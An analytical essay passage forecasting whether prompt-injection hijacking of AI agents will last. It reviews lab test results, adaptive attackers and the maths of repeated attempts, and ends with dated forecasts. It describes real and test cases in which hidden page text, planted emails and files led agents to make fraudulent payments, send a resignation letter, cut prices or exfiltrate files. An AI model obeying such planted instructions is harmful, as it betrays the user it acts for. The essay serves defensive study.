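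This is the same idea as adversarial training on images, with sentences in place of perturbations. It seems to reduce ordinary performance less, since OpenAI found no loss of general capability and no rise in refusals of legitimate requests. One type of attack, which plants fake reasoning for the model to continue, succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol.

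The gains were smaller on attacks from outside OpenAI. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, in which the user is the attacker. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) notes that attacks arriving through tools and external content worked more often. Sol failed on 20.0% of the attacks of this kind in Gray Swan's benchmark, only slightly less than GPT-5.5's 20.8%. GPT-6 Astra improved on that benchmark, where its failure rate fell about threefold, but its rate on OpenAI's own tests of indirect injections fell eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%.

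Astra is also more capable than Sol, so we cannot tell from these figures how much of the threefold drop came from training against GPT-Red. That would require comparing two copies of the same model, only one of which had this training. But Sol was also more capable than GPT-5.5 and did almost no better on Gray Swan's benchmark, so capability alone is unlikely to explain Astra's gain.

Some of the strongest results come from software outside the model. Anthropic uses probes that check incoming content for injected instructions before the model acts on it, and its "auto mode" adds a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions. With auto mode on, no browser attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of 129 scenarios. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 11 scenarios when the model used reasoning and 15 when it did not. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is still statistically compatible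 with a true success rate of up to about 2% in similar scenarios.

Auto mode cut the success rate of browser attacks on Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.08%, or from about 406 of 1,290 attempts to one. Switching to Opus 5 without adding safeguards cut the rate only to 3.7%. Probes without the action classifier were less effective than auto mode, lowering Opus 4.8's rate from 7.0% to 2.1% in coding and from 7.1% to 5.1% in computer use. Switching to Opus 5 instead lowered both rates more than tenfold.

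Permissions can also depend on the model following instructions. OpenAI gives its agents a written policy on when to stop and ask the user, for example before a purchase. In workplace tasks designed to invite mistakes, the policy reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. These tests measured the agent's own errors rather than its resistance to hijacking, and a hijacked agent might ignore the policy along with its other instructions. Separate software can enforce a block even when the agent ignores its instructions.

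A safeguard against misuse can also make a product easier to hijack. To keep people from using Fable 5.1 for hacking, Anthropic passes some of its requests to the older Opus 4.8. In Shade's coding test, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests that received a valid response, and attacks succeeded on 9.8% of the requests it handled. None succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The product was therefore easier to hijack than Fable 5.1 alone appears to be. However, the hacking classifier had labeled the requests that stayed with Fable 5.1 harmless, so they may have contained weaker attacks.

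### Attackers who adapt

Most of these figures come from attacks prepared in advance, which are a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do. Dziemian and colleagues cite *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), in which Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to get past defences with reported attack success rates of 0%. Anthropic cites the same work and says that fixed collections of known attacks can give a false sense of security, which is why it also tests with Shade.

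But Shade was not fully adaptive in the coding test, because Gray Swan had trained it against earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged on the new ones. This makes it a kind of transfer attack. For the September card, Gray Swan trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. The table gives attack success rates per attempt on the same 40 coding scenarios, for models with reasoning. Some requests to the Fable models and Opus 5 went to Opus 4.8 instead.

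| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% | 34.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% |

Opus 5 went from one of the better results to the worst without any change to the model. Much of the apparent progress in coding from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 was therefore resistance to one particular attacker. M-Attack had similarly made newer models look safer against perturbed images than they later proved to be under O-Attack. Sonnet 5, the least capable of the four, was again the hardest to hijack. Every successful attack on Fable 5.1 involved a request that Opus 4.8 answered, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a hijacking. That is encouraging, but the same classifier had again chosen which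 requests Fable 5.1 answered.

The probes also protected the models unevenly, removing about four fifths of the successful attacks on Opus 5 but only about a fifth of those on Sonnet 5. Perhaps the attacks that get past Sonnet 5 are subtler, so the probes are less likely to detect them as instructions. Anthropic expects its two layers to fail independently, since one checks what comes in and the other checks what goes out. That may hold for attacks designed to fool the model alone, but an attacker who practises against the whole system can search for an attack that gets past both layers. In the September browser test, auto mode again stopped every attack on Fable 5.1, but testers had first developed those attacks on the older Claude Opus 4.7. The test therefore does not show how auto mode would perform against an attacker who had practised on it.

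Capable models are also becoming better attackers. In OpenAI's replica of the Gray Swan competition, human participants found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 13% of scenarios, while GPT-Red found one in 84%. Attack success rates in the original competition were therefore low partly because people can find only some of the attacks by hand.

In response to results like the stronger Shade's, Anthropic says the test deliberately favours the attacker. Shade optimises its attacks on the same scenarios that Gray Swan then uses to measure them, and it gets 200 attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know how their target is set up, and every failed attempt increases the risk of detection. Anthropic treats the high rates as stress-test results rather than a forecast of how often customers will suffer a hijacking, though it plans to make the stronger attacker its main coding test.

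This is a fair argument against reading 90.9% as a real-world rate, but an attacker may not need to practise on the original system. OpenAI tested GPT-Red on an AI agent that runs a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red had a description of the machine and a simulated copy of the agent, and it refined its attacks on the copy before using them on the live agent. It got the live agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. Attackers can also make many attempts without returning to the same target. Anthropic itself points out that one email sent to a thousand inboxes can reach every agent that summarises them.

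## How to forecast whether hijacking will last

Hijacking is transient if ordinary scaling and general training make attacks no longer worthwhile, even for attackers who adapt. Forecasting this requires a threshold, a date and a rule for counting attempts. The counting rule matters most, because an agent that resists 99.5% of attempts can still almost certainly fail against an attacker who keeps trying.

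### How success adds up over repeated attempts

If every attempt succeeds with probability $p$, regardless of how earlier attempts went, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Participants in the public competition hijacked Claude Opus 4.5 in 0.5% of attempts. At that rate, 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once 39% of the time, and 1,000 attempts would do so 99% of the time.

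Real attempts are not independent, and measured success rates grow more slowly than this. The table combines results for Opus 4.5 from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and for two later models from TechFeed, a Japanese technology news site. The last column is calculated from the measured rate for one attempt, assuming attempts are independent.

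| Model and test | Attempts | Measured | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks from Gray Swan | 1 | 4.7% | – |
| | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6 operating a screen, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% | – |
| | 200 | 78.6% | Almost 100% |
| Opus 4.6 operating a screen, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% | – |
| Opus 4.8, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 0.5% | – |
| | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
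| Opus 5, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 0.2% | – |
| | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

The gap arises because some scenarios are much easier to break than others. If scenario $s$ has its own success probability $p_s$, the share of scenarios that break within $k$ attempts is

$$1-\mathbb{E}_s\big[(1-p_s)^k\big]$$

The easy scenarios break early, and further attempts add little because the remaining scenarios are hard. If some scenarios never break, the curve levels off at the share of scenarios that can break.

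A simple version of this model fits Opus 4.5 well. In this version, 63% of scenarios have about a 7.5% chance of breaking on each attempt, and the other 37% never break. This matches the measured rates for 1 and 100 attempts, and it predicts about 34% for 10 attempts, close to the measured 33.6%.

However, 100 attempts are too few to distinguish a scenario that never breaks from one that breaks very rarely. If attacks on the resistant 37% of scenarios worked once in 10,000 attempts, only about 1% of them would break within 100 attempts, but 63% would break within 10,000. A scenario that resists every attack in the test may also break under a different one. Gray Swan's stronger attacker hijacked Opus 5 far more often than the earlier one did, so the level at which a curve flattens depends on the attacker as much as on the model.

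If each attempt on Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8% chance of success, eight attempts would have been enough to pass the 78.6% rate measured after 200. The two rates after 200 attempts equal 11/14 and 8/14, so the test may have had as few as 14 scenarios, in which case the safeguards reduced the number of hijacked scenarios from 11 to 8. The agent's environment made a much larger difference. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts on the same model succeeded, even without safeguards.

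Short tests don't show where a curve levels off. Over 15 attempts, the rates for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 grew about elevenfold and tenfold, which is fairly close to proportional growth. Low rates after many attempts are better evidence of progress. *Prompt Injection Robustness* reports that on an older Gray Swan benchmark, attacks succeeded within 100 attempts 4.8% of the time against Anthropic's Mythos Preview and 75.6% of the time against the most vulnerable Gemini model. Opus 4.5's 63% may come from a different version of that benchmark, so the drop to 4.8% is only a rough measure of improvement.

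### From success rates to incidents

A success rate also has to be multiplied by how often agents encounter attacks. If agents carry out $N$ tasks, a share $e$ of the tasks expose them to planted instructions, and a share $p$ of those exposures succeed, the expected number of hijackings is

$$N \times e \times p$$

Suppose agents carry out 100 million tasks a day and one task in 100,000 involves an attack. If 0.2% of attacks succeed, there are two hijackings a day, or about 730 a year. If use then grows tenfold while the success rate halves, there are ten a day. The number of hijackings can therefore rise even as models improve, and attackers have more reason to plant instructions as more agents come into use.

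This average holds even if the attempts are not independent, but dependence affects how the incidents are spread over time. Many people use the same model, so an instruction that works on one person's agent may work on thousands of others doing similar tasks. Even with a low average, incidents could come in large bursts after long quiet periods, so a year without major incidents is weak evidence of safety.

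An attack is worthwhile when the expected gain from exposing one more agent exceeds the cost:

$$p \times \text{gain} > \text{cost}$$

Attacking through a web page or a mass email costs very little per agent, so it can be profitable even if the probability of success, $p$, is small. Limiting what an agent may do reduces the attacker's gain, which can make attacks unprofitable without changing $p$.

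### Attacks outside the laboratory

Criminals have started to try this. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, July 2026) described two campaigns that researchers at the security company Zscaler found on the open web. Both used pages with text that agents could read but people could not see, and manipulated search results to attract visitors.

An attacker disguised a web page as software documentation and used it to tell coding agents to fix an error by buying a worthless $3 licence key. If such a page cost $300 to build and promote, the attacker would need 100 payments to break even. At a success rate of 0.2%, that would take 50,000 visits by agents. The attacker also tried to cheat human programmers through the same site, so did not depend on agents alone.

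The other page imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden instructions for agents to treat it as the real site. An agent could believe it was the real site and still be trying to do its user's task.

Zscaler tested both pages on 26 models using its own agent. Four models, including versions of Llama and Gemini, made the fraudulent payment. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the fake DeBank site as legitimate, but no model did so when it could compare the site with the real one. These tests show that the pages could work on some agents, but they didn't measure how many people lost money. In August 2026, Underhill reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for this kind of attack.

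New products also give attackers new places to plant instructions. Days after Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, an agent that works with a user's local files, the security firm PromptArmor showed in a test that a file with hidden instructions could make Cowork send confidential files to an attacker. VentureBeat reports that this worked on Claude Haiku and Opus 4.5 and needed no human approval. Cowork's restrictions allowed connections to Anthropic's own service, and the files left that way.

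### How earlier forecasts of robustness turned out

Forecasters have tried to predict progress in robustness before. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley ran a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Participants predicted the best results on four benchmarks as of 30 June each year from 2022 to 2025. Three of the benchmarks measured capability: MATH, which consists of competition mathematics problems; MMLU, a multiple-choice test in many academic subjects; and Something Something v2, a test of video recognition. The fourth measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

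| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Robustness was the only area in which progress fell short of the forecast. The RobustBench record had not changed, since the leading network dated from March 2021. The MATH and MMLU results were above the forecasters' 90% intervals, while the CIFAR-10 result was within the range they considered plausible.

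The gap widened afterwards. The contest's forecast for MATH in 2025 was 52%, which Steinhardt found surprisingly high at the time. A 2021 question on Metaculus, another forecasting platform, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, resolved at 94.8% on 1 January 2025. The CIFAR-10 record did not pass 70.4% until 2023, and it has stood at 73.7% since 2024. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks on the leaderboard in July 2026, none published after 2024. In about five years, the record rose less than a third of the way from 66.6% to 90%, Steinhardt's approximation of expert performance.

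The sample is small and includes only one robustness benchmark. The prizes came to about $20 per forecaster for each question, and Hypermind's software didn't let forecasters enter very wide ranges. Forecasters can also learn from such errors. For June 2023, Steinhardt and the Metaculus community both predicted capability results fairly accurately.

CIFAR-10 is probably more useful for forecasting attacks that use perturbations than attacks that use written instructions. A company gains little commercially from a higher score on small photographs, but it can lose customers if its agents are hijacked. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also seems likely to level off near 90%, and nobody has found an equivalent limit for written instructions.

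The record shows why a forecast needs a careful definition of success. One network from 2021 would have exceeded the 70.4% forecast if RobustBench had used its AutoAttack score instead of its lower score under a stronger attack. Resolving a forecast on the day a company announces its results will tend to overstate robustness.

Agents are becoming useful faster than some forecasters expected. In a review of predictions for 2025, the research group Epoch AI and its partners found that the best score on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, reached 72.6%, above the forecast of 60%. If more people use agents as a result, agents will encounter more attacks.

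### The case that hijacking will fade

Optimists can point to how much less often attacks succeed against each recent generation of models. After Opus 5 with safeguards resisted every browser attack in Anthropic's tests, The Decoder ran the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The security researcher Bruce Schneier had warned that companies could optimise agents for speed, intelligence or security but not all three, yet he also noted the improvement in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

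Developers also have advantages over outside attackers. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that the company uses to protect its browser agent. Like GPT-Red, it refines its attacks on a simulated copy of the agent. It can also read the agent's full reasoning, which outsiders cannot see, so OpenAI expects it to find many weaknesses before they do.

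In one case, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against attacks like this and released it to all Atlas users. Updating an agent this way is much quicker than training a new model from scratch, and each update can make the attacker's earlier work useless.

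Permissions can limit the damage from attacks that still get through. OpenAI advises people to keep the agent logged out of websites when a task doesn't need an account. If the agent has no access to a user's bank account, for example, an attacker who hijacks it can't use it to take money from that account.

All of these defences target attackers, though, so they could make hijacking rare without showing that models become robust on their own. OpenAI puts its confidence in constant work against new attacks and doesn't claim that a larger model would make that work unnecessary.

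### The case that hijacking will last

OpenAI wrote in the same December 2025 post that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to scams aimed at people. It expects attackers to keep adapting and defenders to keep making attacks harder. Fortune reported that Brave, which makes a competing browser, considers every AI-powered browser vulnerable to such attacks.

Two weeks before OpenAI's post, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre gave a more fundamental reason for pessimism in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, one of its technical directors. The article compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which text that an attacker enters on a website runs as a command in the site's database. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the text, so the database never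 treats the text as a command.

A language model has no such separation, even when developers mark part of its input as data. David C therefore argues that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and that no one should use a language model for a task where the remaining risk is unacceptable. This is a change from two years earlier, when the centre said that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025).

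Even SQL injection lasted a long time. Researchers described it in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, after websites had come to depend on databases without adequate protection. The attacks became rare only after another decade of breaches and better default settings. Prompt injection got its name in 2022, and companies are now adding agents to their products as quickly as websites adopted databases.

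Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", argues that a partial fix is not good enough. He says that if protection against SQL injection worked only 99% of the time, no activity that relies on SQL databases would be safe (Willison, 2025). A parameterised query works every time, and a developer who forgets to use one can fix the mistake completely.

Willison and OpenAI disagree partly because they use different standards. For a database of medical records, a single breach may be unacceptable. For small purchases, a company might accept occasional fraud as long as the losses stay low, as OpenAI's comparison with scams suggests. If hijacking is judged by the losses it causes, it could become a minor problem in shopping but remain a serious one wherever an agent has access to secrets.

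The evidence on adaptive attackers favours the view that hijacking will last. Retrained attackers beat the Go defences that Tseng and colleagues tested, and they also erased much of the apparent progress Claude models had made against hijacking in coding. Opus 5 had a perfect result in the browser but has not faced an equally demanding test there.

David C recommends a way to limit damage without trusting the model's judgement. Under this rule, which comes from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose content it reads. An agent that has just read a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger may do. The rule would block most serious hijackings, but it would also stop the agent from doing much of what makes it useful, such as booking a flight after reading an invitation. Companies that want capable agents will be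 tempted to relax it.

### Questions with dates and thresholds

Forecasters need to ask separate questions about models without special protection and about finished products, because defences could work even if scale doesn't. They also need to separate perturbations from written instructions, because progress against one is weak evidence of progress against the other.

The choice of test depends on what companies publish. In May 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported success rates over repeated attempts on several kinds of agent, while OpenAI gave a single score for one kind and Google published no prompt-injection results. OpenAI has since reported results on Gray Swan's benchmark. Independent tests would be better for resolving the questions below, because a company can stop publishing results that make its products look bad.

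| Question | Recent result for comparison | Probability of yes |
|---|---|---|
| **Perturbations, ordinary scaling.** By the end of 2028, will an open vision-language model with no adversarial training keep at least half its normal accuracy on general questions under a strong white-box attack at 4/255? | LLaVA fell from 71.5% to 0.3% | 3% |
| **Perturbations, products.** By the end of 2028, will the best published attack that sends no queries succeed on under 10% of images at 8/255 against the main models of at least two of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic? | 47.7% on average for six frontier models | 20% |
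| **Instructions, ordinary scaling.** By the end of 2028, will attacks on Gray Swan's benchmark succeed less than 5% of the time within 15 attempts against an open model with no training against prompt injection and no safeguards? | Single replayed attacks worked 53% of the time on the largest Qwen3-VL | 10% |
| **Instructions, products.** By the end of 2027, will an attacker trained against a complete product, including its safeguards, break under 5% of scenarios within 200 attempts in each of coding, browsing and computer use? | 57.1% for Opus 4.6 operating a screen | 15% |
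| **Incidents.** By the end of 2027, will a company, court or government agency confirm that hijacked agents cost users at least $1 million in total? | Zscaler documented two campaigns by July 2026 | 60% |

The probabilities are rough judgements. For the two questions about products, the test should happen at least six months after a model's release, so that attackers have time to adapt. Without that delay, a new model could pass only because the available attacks were designed for its predecessors.

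The 3% is for the possibility that a much larger vision encoder would behave differently from those researchers have tested. No ordinarily trained model has come close to being robust so far. Products are more likely to become robust because robust encoders already exist and a large company could afford to train one. But companies have shown little sign of using them and have limited reason to start while written instructions remain the easier way to hijack an agent.

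Ordinary scaling has a somewhat better chance against adversarial instructions, since a model can read an instruction correctly and still not follow it. But a larger model's resistance could be hard to interpret, because a developer who trains a new model on the answers of a well-defended one may pass on some of its resistance without training against attacks directly. A model trained that way should not count as robust on its own.

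The 15% for products reflects both the rapid fall in fixed attacks' success rates and the much higher rates that newly trained attackers still achieve. At the same pace, the rates for fixed attacks would soon be below the threshold, but a product has to pass in all three settings at once. A product that asks the user to approve every important action might pass earlier, but people may not want to use it.

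Major losses seem more likely than not because attacks don't need a high success rate to cause them. Criminals are already building tools, agents have begun to handle payments, and one instruction can reach many copies of the same model. The main reason for doubt is that victims may not know, or be able to prove, that an agent was hijacked, so losses could pass $1 million without anyone confirming the total.
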